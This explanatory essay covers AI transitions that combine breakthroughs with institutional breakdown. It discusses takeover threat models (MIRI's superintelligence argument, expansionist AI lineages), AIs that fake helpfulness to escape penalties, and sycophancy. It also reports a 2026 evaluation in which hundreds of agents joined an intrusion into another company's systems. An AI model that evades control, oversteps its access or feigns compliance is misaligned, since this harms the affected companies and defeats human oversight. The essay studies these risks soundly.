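# AI transitions that bring breakthroughs and institutional breakdown at once

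## What a mixed transition is

A mixed transition is a period in which large gains in knowledge, health or output arrive together with the failure of institutions that people rely on, and neither cancels the other. Mathematics had a small example in late 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that he had found the proof working with Claude, the company's AI model. Seven weeks earlier, arXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before peer review, had limited every author to two new papers a month because its volunteer moderators could not keep up with the papers people now write with AI's help.

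Many writers on advanced AI expect it to turn out either very well or catastrophically, with little chance of anything in between. Someone who holds this view can accept that arXiv is in trouble but consider that a minor disturbance on the way to one of those outcomes. Whether that is reasonable depends a good deal on what "anything in between" means, and people use the phrase to mean at least four different things.

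### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A breakthrough is a large and lasting gain in what people can know, make or cure. Proving a famous theorem may well be a breakthrough, but it is not enough to make AI transformative. An institution is a lasting set of rules and the bodies that apply them. Examples include courts, regulators, universities, markets, elections and, on a small scale, arXiv. An institution breaks down when it can no longer do its job, even if it still exists in name.

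Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good for people. These aims can conflict. A chatbot that drafts a weak paper or a hopeless lawsuit on request does what its user intends, but ten thousand such requests may overwhelm the moderators or clerks who have to read the results. Institutions can therefore break down even if AI systems obey their developers and users perfectly.

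An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential catastrophes into three endpoints: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real influence over where civilization goes. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster that kills billions but leaves the survivors free and able to rebuild is not existential. The definition may well cover a rich and healthy population that can never again change its own course.

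A mixed transition can therefore lead into an existential catastrophe, by more than one route. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability in two:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, E is any of the three endpoints, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three if C happens. The paper gives no numbers, so the following are invented for illustration. If catastrophe has a 10% chance and the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards is 90%, the first term is 1%. If the decay of courts, ministries and research bodies lowers Q to 70%, the first term rises to 3%, even though the catastrophe is no more likely. The second term covers routes to an endpoint without such a catastrophe, such as a slow and irreversible handover of decisions to machines. Weak institutions could raise both terms.

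### Four meanings of "neither utopia nor collapse"

VentureBeat's *Between utopia and collapse*, an opinion piece by Gary Grossman of the communications firm Edelman, is typical of how people discuss the middle ground. Grossman places the future somewhere between the gentle ascent to abundance described by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the "jackpot" of William Gibson's novel *The Peripheral*, a slow cascade of climate disasters, pandemics and economic collapse. He expects "real gains, but also real dislocation", a difficult path to any abundance, and some communities that thrive while others fray. These are separate forecasts, and a person could accept any one without the others.

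The harms of a mixed transition may come before the benefits. Gibson's jackpot is the extreme case, in which technology advances only after society has fractured. How good or bad such a future is depends on how long the harms last, who lives through them, and whether the benefits actually follow.

Some groups or countries may gain while others lose and are never compensated. Raskin (2003), of the Tellus Institute, a research organization in Boston, described such a future, called Fortress World, in which elites live in protected enclaves and an impoverished majority lives outside.

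In a mixed transition, some functions of society may improve while others fail, and the same people may experience both. Mathematical publishing in 2026 shows signs of this. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich wrote that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. He compared 656 arXiv papers from before August 2026 with 137 from August and September. The share with a major error, meaning that a central claim needs reworking, fell from 5.95% to 1.46%. The second figure represents only two papers, so it is weak evidence. But the share in which no counterexample turned up also rose, from 36% to 61%. Chance is unlikely to explain that rise, though a change in the mix of papers could explain some of it. Papers seem to be getting more accurate while the people who sort and referee them fall behind.

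Or the final state itself may be mediocre. The upheaval could end without any collapse, with disease rare and everybody comfortable, but with people permanently settled into arrangements much worse than ones they could have had. Some philosophers doubt that such endings are likely. According to the claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, possible futures cluster near worthless or near the best possible, whatever we do.

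Arguments about one kind of mixed transition often fail for another. The argument that later abundance will make up for early hardship has some force when the same people live through both. It has none for the majority outside the walls of Fortress World, who will get no share of the abundance. Redistribution would help them, but it is no remedy where the state can no longer collect taxes or enforce court rulings. Similarly, a cheap cure for cancer would not help a failing court system resolve lawsuits. And even if the long-run future will probably be either superb or worthless, decades of both breakthroughs and breakdown could come first.

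### What counts as breakdown

Sienicki and Sienicki do not set a numerical threshold for the collapse of a civilization. They leave whoever assesses a particular case to specify which functions matter, how much of each has been lost, and how much would have to return to count as recovery. The same procedure works for a single institution, and it helps distinguish breakdown from three milder things.

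Reform, falling trust and ordinary disruption all differ from institutional breakdown. Gault (2026) described reforms at arXiv in the year before its cap. It stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, began to require that an existing author endorse each new author, and threatened a year's ban for anyone who submitted AI "slop". Its moderators kept screening papers under the new rules. Falling trust is a change in opinion, which may not match how well an institution works. Litigants may despise a court even though it decides their cases and enforces its judgments. Distrust can cause breakdown, because people who distrust a court may stop obeying it, but low trust alone does not mean the court has failed. Ordinary disruption is temporary, as when a computer fault shuts a tax office for a week and the staff then work through the backlog.

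However, a job can still get done after the institution that used to do it breaks down. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. No referee could read it, but the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the volunteers confirmed that the code proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis and ran the exported proof through several independent checking programs. If journals stopped refereeing theorems and programs like these took over, the journals would have broken down, but mathematicians could still tell a valid proof from an invalid one. They might still lose the help that referees give in understanding a proof. After certifying Alpöge's proof, the volunteers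 were still waiting for people to explain its new ideas.

Backlogs are the easiest sign of breakdown to observe, but they are also easy to misread. A court that receives 110 cases a month and closes 100 adds ten to its backlog each month. After five years, 600 cases are waiting, and a new one takes six months to reach the front. If a queue is long but stays the same length, the court is slow. If it keeps growing, the court cannot keep up with the present rate of filing, and eventually the budget, the standard of care or the litigants' patience has to change.

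*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when it also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That total is a poor test of the cap, however, since part of the cap's purpose was to share moderators' time more fairly. arXiv is under strain but has not broken down, because it still screens and posts papers, even if some are weeks late.

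Unenforced law is a stronger sign of breakdown. The gap widens between the violations officials know about and those they act on, and in the extreme case they stop applying a statute that has never been repealed. Lost revenue is a sign when a government cannot collect what people owe under its own laws, but not when a parliament votes to cut a tax.

These measures need to be read together. A backlog can shrink because people have given up on the court, or because those with money have moved to private arbitration. Filings can rise because courts have become easier to use. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reported a Stanford finding that more than a third of this year's civil suits outside debt collection in two Californian counties show signs of AI use. Some of those plaintiffs may have had no practical way to sue before. But *Judges Warn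 That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that judges on a Florida appeal court regard AI-written filings as a threat to the courts' ability to function.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that collapse and renewal are linked is older than the worry about AI. In the 1980s the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling described the link as the adaptive cycle, based largely on forests. Fast-growing plants take over open ground. Over decades, slower species crowd them out and lock up most of the nutrients, and the forest becomes rich, tightly connected and brittle. Then a fire or insect outbreak releases in one season the nutrients that built up over a century. In the last phase, reorganization, the nutrients freed by the collapse and the surviving seeds produce a new stand, which may or may not resemble the old one.

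Holling and Lance Gunderson applied the cycle to economies and governments in *Panarchy* (2002), with small, fast cycles nested inside large, slow ones. A burnt patch recovers because the forest around it still has seed. By analogy, a failed court system can draw on the state's money and law to rebuild only if the state still works. The analogy is loose, and nothing in the cycle guarantees that the new forest will be better than the old one. In Holling's cycle the loss also comes before the gain, whereas in a mixed transition they happen together, and the same technology may contribute to both.

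The Global Scenario Group, an international team that first met in 1995, approached possible futures through sustainability. In *Branch Points* (1997), Gallopín, Hammond and colleagues sorted the world's possible futures into three classes, all compatible with the trends of the day: Conventional Worlds, in which present patterns essentially continue; Barbarization, which is fundamental change for the worse; and Great Transitions, which are fundamental change for the better. Five years later, in *Great Transition*, Raskin, Banuri and colleagues judged a Great Transition possible "though perhaps improbable". *Journey to Earthland*, an extract on Resilience from a later book by Raskin, describes how Barbarization happens: crises pile up until markets and governments can no longer correct them, which leads to either Fortress World or Breakdown.

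Breakdown in these scenarios means something much larger than the failure of a court or a repository. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, reviewed the scenario literature and defined breakdown as the "collapse of human society". It grouped scenarios by whether their writers expected conditions to deteriorate, stay the same or improve. None of these groups fits a world in which medicine improves and the courts stop working. Fortress World comes closest, but its division is between people who get the gains and people who are shut out of them.

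Writers on AI have since taken four views of where a mixed transition leads. Some think it cannot last, because AI strong enough to bring the gains will soon bring about a decisively good or bad outcome. Others expect AI to force institutions to change, because it alters how easily people can bargain with, monitor and govern one another. A more pessimistic group expects harm to accumulate while output grows, until people have lost their influence or a further shock brings down a weakened society. A fourth group expects institutions to absorb AI slowly and with difficulty, much as they absorbed earlier technologies.

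These writers disagree about whether failing institutions would stop AI progress or AI would repair the institutions first. They also disagree about whether the value of the future is close to all or nothing. If it is not, thinking in terms of two outcomes may have led alignment researchers to work on the wrong problems.

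## The view that mixed outcomes do not last

Some writers think a mixed period would soon end in one extreme or the other. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues against this view, calls it "all or nothing". On this view, either people fail to align AI and lose power permanently, or they succeed and use AI to solve all their other problems, presumably including failing courts.

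There are two main stories about how the mixed period ends. In one, a superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science and warfare) arrives soon and determines the outcome. In the other, AI improves gradually and treats people fairly kindly, but people still lose out over some decades.

### A sudden superintelligence

The best-known statement of the sudden story is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, roughly the first two thirds retell a story that circulated on mailing lists and blogs mostly between 2005 and 2008. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case more briefly.

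MIRI starts from the premise that AI progress won't stop at human ability. In Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year, and MIRI expects a similar jump in science and engineering. AI that can do AI research can also speed up its own improvement.

MIRI argues that such a system would probably have the wrong goals, because developers train for good behavior, and many different goals can produce good behavior in training. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who crave junk food. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to push humans aside, and it would be able to. MIRI imagines it as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than we do, or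 about two centuries of thought a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but argues that the delay would not be enough to save us.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects an AI takeover by default. But according to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, he sees a roughly 25 to 30% chance of a much better future.

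In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) says he thinks survival requires an unlikely chain of events, while catastrophe does not. He lists what has to go right. There has to be some way of using early AI to prevent disaster, and a leading developer has to know of it and have time to carry it out, which probably requires a lead of several years or unusually cautious rivals. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem. Managers have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology.

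As an invented example, if there were ten such requirements, each with an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 11%. If all ten were always met or missed together, it would be 80%. Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is, but he thinks that competence is low and cites the US government's response to COVID. A commenter, titotal, raised a problem that applies whether or not the requirements are correlated, which is that Soares assumes, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Someone who gave that premise a 50% chance would put the chance of ruin much lower.

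The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputes two reasons to think a misaligned superintelligence might still leave people with a tolerable life. The first is that it might care about them slightly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* replies that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and need not give people a respectable share of its resources. The second is that it might find people useful. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* replies that happy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

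Thompson (2025) disagrees on economic grounds. In his model, even a greedy superintelligence does not take everything. If there are several, people can flee to a rival that treats them better. If there is only one, it has a stake in what humans produce, much as a secure autocrat would rather tax a country every year than loot it once. This would be a lasting middle outcome, though not an attractive one. But it depends on people producing something the superintelligence wants and could not get with fewer resources on its own. MIRI denies this, pointing out that we did not keep trading with horses after the car was invented. Thompson's result may well hold for a while and then fail as machines improve.

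The case for a sudden transition depends on how fast AI develops. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The problem* objected that superintelligence will arrive in a crucially different world if AIs roughly as good as humans at research and computer security have already existed for several years. The length of that interval is also partly a choice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, so that the last stretch of development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

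### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

In October 2025, a writer who shares MIRI's pessimism tried to reach a similar conclusion from much more optimistic assumptions. In his scenario, a global halt is politically impossible, but the first superintelligences are somewhat nice, and developers get to run many informative experiments on AI of near-human ability. People use AI they can control to build defenses that catch runaway systems, and Earth becomes a protected zone with something like property rights. They lack only a full solution to alignment, which would let them safely rely on AI far smarter than themselves. He considers these assumptions very unrealistic but grants them for the sake of argument.

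Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so there will soon be many lineages, or families of AIs descended from a common original. Some lineages will be expansionist, taking whatever resources they can and building successors that do the same. This may do little harm at first, because the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy, but eventually the unclaimed resources run out. Power is divided among many competing centers, so no single coalition can restrain everybody. Natural selection then favors lineages that seize more, because they leave more descendants. Kindness to slow, weak humans uses resources that the most ruthless lineages keep for themselves. Later generations of AI therefore have to stay kind, not just the first ones.

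This reasoning owes a lot to the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present the "dream time". For most of history, population grew to use up any surplus, and most people lived near subsistence. In the last few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, so we have been able to afford things like beautiful, inefficient buildings and care for strangers. If selection for expansion returns, this surplus will disappear.

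The October argument ends with a guess that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years after such a takeoff. Its author also counts it as a loss if machines upload people without clear consent, or if people have to give up much of their humanity to keep pace. He thinks even the 80-year figure is very unrealistic, since fast minds could live through centuries in one of our years. He holds these views with moderate confidence and says he is very uncertain about the model. He concludes that people who hope to muddle through still have to solve deep alignment problems, and have to do it early, while AIs that care about anything subtle are strong enough to set up permanent safeguards.

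That claim is weaker than the sudden story. Several decades of better medicine and struggling institutions would be a mixed transition, and for many people alive today it would last the rest of their lives.

### Whether one expansionist lineage is enough

The argument needs only one lineage to turn expansionist, but a small lineage matters only if it keeps a growth advantage for long enough. Suppose it starts with a millionth of what everyone else has and doubles its holdings every year, while the others double theirs every two years. It catches up in about 40 years. If it instead grows at 3% a year and the others at 2%, it needs about 1,400 years. Both cases assume that nobody stops it.

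Selection may not favor expansion. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful to them, which tends to produce sycophancy, not a desire to dominate. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar point about dogs, in a passage a reader posted under Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Dogs evolve, but breeders decide which ones reproduce, and most breeders want them friendly. The forum user random developer expects selection to win eventually but says it is weak for now, because a model's weights are normally frozen and people produce each new generation through a slow process.

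But breeders have to keep control of breeding, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modeled what happens when they might not. In their model, lineages of AI compete, and each devotes some of its activity to helping humans, which slows its own growth. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits a whole lineage at once, and people prefer to restore the AIs that have helped them. Helping humans therefore insures a lineage against shocks, so selection can favor it even if no AI cares about people, as long as people can tell which AIs help and the AIs cannot easily restore themselves.

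Both conditions can erode. AIs may get better at self-repair, or become so numerous that human help makes little difference. People may also stop checking AIs, because whoever checks does the work while everyone shares the benefit. Punishing unhelpful AIs is hard to get right. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a penalty on AIs judged unhelpful favors real compliance only if it cuts their copying by between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, AIs that ignore humans do better, and above it, AIs that fake helpfulness do. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The episode is evidence about evading control, not about selection, because those agents were not a lineage competing for resources.

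Once AIs can outgrow humans without human help, the model produces almost no intermediate outcomes. Human numbers grow without limit if helpful behavior ever rises above a required level, and fall to zero if it stays clearly below that level. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only the random shocks, and humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of them. They describe two runs in detail. Humans flourished in the one with five early shocks to AI and dwindled in the one with a single early shock, because the extra shocks held the AIs back while human numbers grew.

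This is probably the best formal support for the claim that mixed outcomes do not last, but some of that support comes from the model's assumptions. In the model, AI that does not help humans harms them, and the harm increases with the number of AIs per person, so the two populations cannot coexist without affecting each other. The result also reverses if AIs cannot restore themselves. As the human population declines, people repair fewer AIs, shocks reduce the AI population, and the human population recovers. In Lo and Zhao's simulation of this case, the AI population then starts growing again, so the mixed outcome has no obvious end.

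*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) tests the selection step differently, by modelling AIs that design their own successors. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise over the generations and may even fall to zero. It does converge to its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. The selection step therefore depends on easy copying more than it first seems to, because copying lets a successful expansionist stay expansionist.

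### Whether defense can hold

An expansionist lineage must also be able to take what others have. According to the October argument, defense may have the advantage at first, but it probably could not hold for long against a rival with the resources of whole stars.

A reader objected that if a region of space can be defended so well that attacking it is impossible or not worthwhile, people who fall behind would lose the rest of the universe but survive. Earth could remain a comfortable enclave. Whether that counts as one of the extremes depends partly on the definition, since the residents might be rich and safe but have no say over anything beyond their borders. Nobody knows whether such a defense is possible.

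An agreement among the AIs could also provide protection, and they might be much better than we are at making agreements. They would have to make it before selection changed what they want. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a fairly stable balance of many AIs that compete and cooperate, but allows that they might still copy themselves until they reach Malthusian limits, where resources cover only upkeep. Such a balance could be stable for the AIs while leaving very little for people.

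### Replies from 1712 and from Hanson

One reply is that much of the danger is real but the remedy is wrong. Someone in 1712 who saw the first industrial steam engines, understood that they would change the world and wanted to make sure it went well might have foreseen mills, ships and trains, but not radio, nuclear weapons or the effect of Twitter on American democracy. Any detailed plan he made for a permanently good future would have failed, and might have done serious harm if anyone had enforced it. On this view, it is better to deal with problems that are already visible, including the risk that a body powerful enough to restrain every AI lineage could become an inescapable tyranny.

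The October argument largely accepted that planning of this sort goes wrong, and gave communism as an example, but held that people could still work out some constraints in advance. The steam engine comparison is good evidence against confident, detailed plans, but it does not show that proceeding without one ends well. The observer in that comparison could have correctly predicted that engines would replace many horses without foreseeing Twitter.

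Hanson also expects drastic change, but he does not think it has to be bad. He objects that if training or selection makes later minds unpredictable, joyless and deadly to the weak, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, then we should fear any descendants who differ from us, including human ones. He argued in an earlier post, *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, that our descendants will be "unaligned" even without AI, because human cultures are very flexible and their values have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

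Much of this is about whether to mind the outcome, and a person could agree with Hanson and still expect biological humans to disappear. He says it is "far from assured" that older minds would get to retire on their investments. A commenter on the earlier post thought Hanson had passed too quickly over the difference between descendants who disagree with us and a machine that kills everyone. But one of Hanson's doubts is about how events unfold. He questions whether all human influence must come early, and suggests there may be a long period in which people watch how AIs behave and reward what they like. If so, the mixed period could last a long time, and what people did during it would matter.

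### What would count against the view

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument that critics can answer. They are partly right to call the stories unfalsifiable. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to act nice until it can win, so good behavior before that point would not reassure MIRI. Most people alive today would also not live to see whether an 80-year forecast was correct.

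The premises of this view are easier to check than the outcomes it predicts. The claim that AI will advance suddenly would be much less plausible if AI matched human researchers in every field, did most AI research for several years, and still improved only steadily. AI that is superhuman at some things and poor at others would not count against the claim, because MIRI expects weak systems to be like that. Soares says it would overturn his view if humanity rapidly became much more competent about advanced AI than it seems to be about everything else. A slowdown that the United States and China had agreed on and could verify would be a good first sign of that competence.

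A record of people catching AIs that copy themselves without permission would be evidence against the smooth story, provided that catching them did not take more resources as the AIs improved. Stronger evidence would be AIs that kept serving people through many generations even though they could repair and copy themselves without us. Good behavior before AIs reach that independence is weaker evidence, because even the pessimists expect selection to favor AIs that people find useful until then.

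## The view that AI will force a change of institutions

The economist Samuel Hammond expects governments to be in serious trouble well before any superintelligence arrives, even if AI systems do what people ask of them. He made the case in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays that first appeared in his newsletter, Second Best. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he is now chief economist, published the series. He thinks AI safety has a large blind spot because it deals mostly with AI's direct effects. Discussions of internet safety in the early 2000s were about identity theft, cybercrime and child exploitation, but he argues that the internet's effects on politics, including its part in the Arab Spring, turned out to matter more.

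Hammond traces the gains from AI and the breakdown of institutions to the same cause. AI makes it easier to find people, bargain with them and check that they keep their word. This makes an economy more productive but also removes one of the main reasons many public bodies exist.

### Why firms and governments exist

The theory behind this view comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why firms exist if markets work so well. His answer, according to Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase*, was that markets are costly to use. A bakery owner could hire a stranger every morning at that day's price, but would have to find someone, agree on terms and watch them work. Employing a baker is usually cheaper. Economists call the costs of finding, bargaining with and monitoring people transaction costs. These costs also help explain why one giant firm does not make everything, since in the Cato Institute's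 account of Coase, a firm keeps growing only while its savings on them outweigh the diminishing returns to management.

Coase saw the government as a kind of "super-firm" that replaces many separate bargains with a rule. The economics website The Unbroken Window points out that ordinary firms, unlike the government, face competition and so have to keep their administrative costs down.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) considered a factory whose smoke harms its neighbors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the smoke costs each of 1,000 neighbors $50, and that a filter would cost $20,000. Installing it would leave the factory and its neighbors $30,000 better off in total. But if reaching and enforcing a deal costs $40 per neighbor, the total of $40,000 exceeds that gain, and it makes more sense for a government to tax the smoke or require the filter. If AI agents cut the cost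 to $1 per neighbor, the deal can go ahead without the government. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AI agents to make such deals practical where blunt regulation is now the only realistic option.

### Why private bodies would gain most

Easier monitoring can make a government grow. Hammond himself cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railroads and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, and as they made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials, the bureaucracy grew. AI could have the same effect, since it makes an agency easier to run as well as easier to do without. We can't tell from Coase's theory which effect will be larger.

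Hammond gives two reasons to expect liberal governments to lose ground. One is that constitutions limit what they can do with AI. He imagines an almost perfect AI lie detector, which the Fifth Amendment would let an American defendant refuse to take. American law also stops employers from requiring lie detector tests, but nobody could enforce that rule once employers could run the test on a secret recording of an employee's face. The most intrusive monitoring would therefore move into private hands.

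His other reason is that businesses adopt AI faster than governments do. The Civitas Institute blames this on the cost of the best models, a lack of technical support and public unease. Even a government that has a good tool may be unable to use it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose fraud detection system flagged fake firms. Inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

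But governments do adopt AI. According to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, the French government built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments, and 20% of state-level legislative staffers in the United States reported using AI. Bullock and colleagues count more than 1,000 uses in US federal agencies. These counts don't show whether agencies are doing their jobs faster. But Hammond's argument depends on governments falling behind businesses, and businesses are slow as well. In *AI at the Ground-Level for Business*, Pethokoukis (2026) expects many established firms to learn to use AI efficiently, but only eventually.

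### Taxis in New York

Hammond's main example of government losing a public function is taxi regulation. A passenger who hails a cab knows nothing about the driver, so cities license drivers and set fares. Ride-sharing apps such as Uber and Lyft match riders with drivers, set prices, and track routes and ratings. Hammond says taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, which moved the market's governance from a public commission to competing private platforms.

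The fall was large, but somewhat smaller than that. Fortune (2016) reported 11.1 million trips by taxi in April 2016, 4.7 million by Uber, about 750,000 by Lyft and 450,000 by Via, which gives taxis about 65% of the total. Taxi trips had fallen 9% in a year while Uber's had risen 121%, so a year earlier taxis must have had about 85% of the trips that they and Uber made between them. The apps overtook taxis in February 2017, according to Viewing NYC's *Ride-Sharing Services Like Lyft and Via Now Have 65% More Pickups*. By 2019 they had 74% of the market, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City*. These sources may count trips differently, but together they suggest that taxis' share fell from around 85% to around 26% in four years. Total demand also doubled in that time, so many app trips did not replace taxi trips.

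Some drivers lost income as a result. Staten Islander (2026) reported that the city's green cab drivers' daily earnings fell from $114 in May 2015 to roughly $52 this February, when the apps carried 19.8 million trips.

Hammond's claim about governance is weaker than his claim about market share. New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission still licenses app drivers and has regulated their pay since 2019, as Uber acknowledges on its website. For a while, the apps "had all the information, and we didn't", the commission's acting head, Bill Heinzen, told Fox 5 NY in *A look at the impact ride-sharing has had on NYC's taxis*. The commission then obtained the data and began using it to make policy. Taxis have also partly recovered. AutoMarketplace (2025) reported that yellow cab trips rose 20% in the year to August 2025, probably in part because Uber now sends passengers to them.

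So private companies took over matching, pricing and ratings, while the public body kept licensing and gained a role in pay. A city has an advantage that other regulators may lack, because the cars have to drive on its streets. Regulators would find it harder to catch up with a service that exists only online.

### Two ways out of the narrow corridor

Hammond was an anarchist in his teens, but came to believe that liberty depends on a strong government that society can restrain. He borrows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor between an absent Leviathan, where the state is too weak to protect people from one another, and a despotic Leviathan, where society is too weak to restrain the state. Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign powerful enough to keep the peace. Hammond compares Switzerland and Afghanistan, which both have mountains and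 strong local loyalties. Switzerland's local governments work within a common legal order, but Afghanistan's state was so weak that the Taliban could provide order instead.

Bullock and colleagues argue that the corridor is narrow because states and social groups both keep trying to gain power. The right balance also differs from one country to another, so countries cannot simply copy it, and new technology can upset the balance. They cite research by Van Noort suggesting that factory employment favored democracy by making mass protest easier to organize and harder to suppress. If so, the balance in today's democracies may depend partly on an economy that AI is about to change.

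AI strengthens both the state and society. In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology interview, Hammond says AI helps security agencies process more data but could also give individuals the power of a CIA agent. He asks listeners to imagine waking up to find that everyone has glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could get used to having no privacy, they could line their homes with copper and wear leaded underwear, or the government could confiscate the glasses and keep them for itself. Hammond expects some mixture of these and thinks some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable. A country could also go from one side of the corridor to the other, because a government that sees AI as a threat to its authority will be tempted to clamp down.

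Bullock and colleagues describe three ways artificial general intelligence (AGI) could upset the balance. They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

AGI could take over decisions that officials now make case by case. The IRS, the US tax agency, audits many low earners who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software. Better AI could handle the complicated returns of the rich. But enforcement could become too strict. In 2022 US regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. Human drivers often do the same and police can overlook it, but regulators can see every instance when software does it.

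AGI could also restructure agencies, so that officials mostly supervise many AI agents, and some departments grow while others disappear. Human officials have their own loyalties and motives, and Bullock and colleagues think it is unclear whether AI agents would reliably have similar ones.

Finally, AI could change how citizens influence government. It could help legislators take account of what millions of people want, whereas a single representative now speaks for a whole district. The paper gives the example of Community Notes, a system already in use on the social network X. It attaches a correction to a post if enough users find the correction helpful, and favors corrections supported by people with opposing politics. But people could also use similar tools to manipulate others or organize a coup.

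The 2025 paper takes a less definite position than Hammond's essays on whether AI will weaken or strengthen governments. In 2023 Hammond expected liberal governments to weaken overall, while the paper treats an overpowerful state as an equally real danger.

### The default scenario

In September 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation republished Part III of the series, in which Hammond imagines what happens if the US government reacts to AI at its usual slow pace. He assumes that AI will be at least as destabilizing as the printing press, which he blames for civil wars.

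Around 2029, AI becomes as capable as people at most tasks. Alignment gets easier as models grow, and the largest are "eminently controllable". By the early 2030s, new drugs and medical devices pile up at the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, and patients turn to gray markets and state laws that let them skip federal approval. Output rises sharply, but regulators cannot keep track of it. Income shifts from labor to capital, AI accountants make everybody's taxes more complicated, and the IRS audits fewer and fewer people. Lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private AI judges that can decide them in an afternoon.

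By the late 2030s, robots are speeding up physical production too. Families leave public schools for AI tutors and private groups, neighborhoods buy their own drones, and the federal government now does little more than manage contracts. In the 2040s, the United States would be a failed state without its scattered private cities, some of which do well.

Hammond calls this techno-feudalism and thinks it has attractions. His model is the airport, where people who want to fly give up rights they would defend on the street. A private provider can exclude troublemakers, has a reputation to protect, and can bind itself by contract. Anyone who dislikes the terms can leave, though that helps little unless somewhere better will let them in.

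The scenario is fully a mixed transition, combining great gains with institutional failures that misaligned AI did not cause. However, it depends heavily on American politics. Hammond blames the Senate filibuster, judicial review, procurement rules and public sector unions for blocking reform, while in his scenario high-trust countries with ministerial governments manage to reform their civil services. Falling transaction costs put pressure on every country, but the outcome depends on each country's politics. By the 2040s, some countries are police states or monarchies, some have collapsed, and others are open societies with efficient digital governments like Estonia's.

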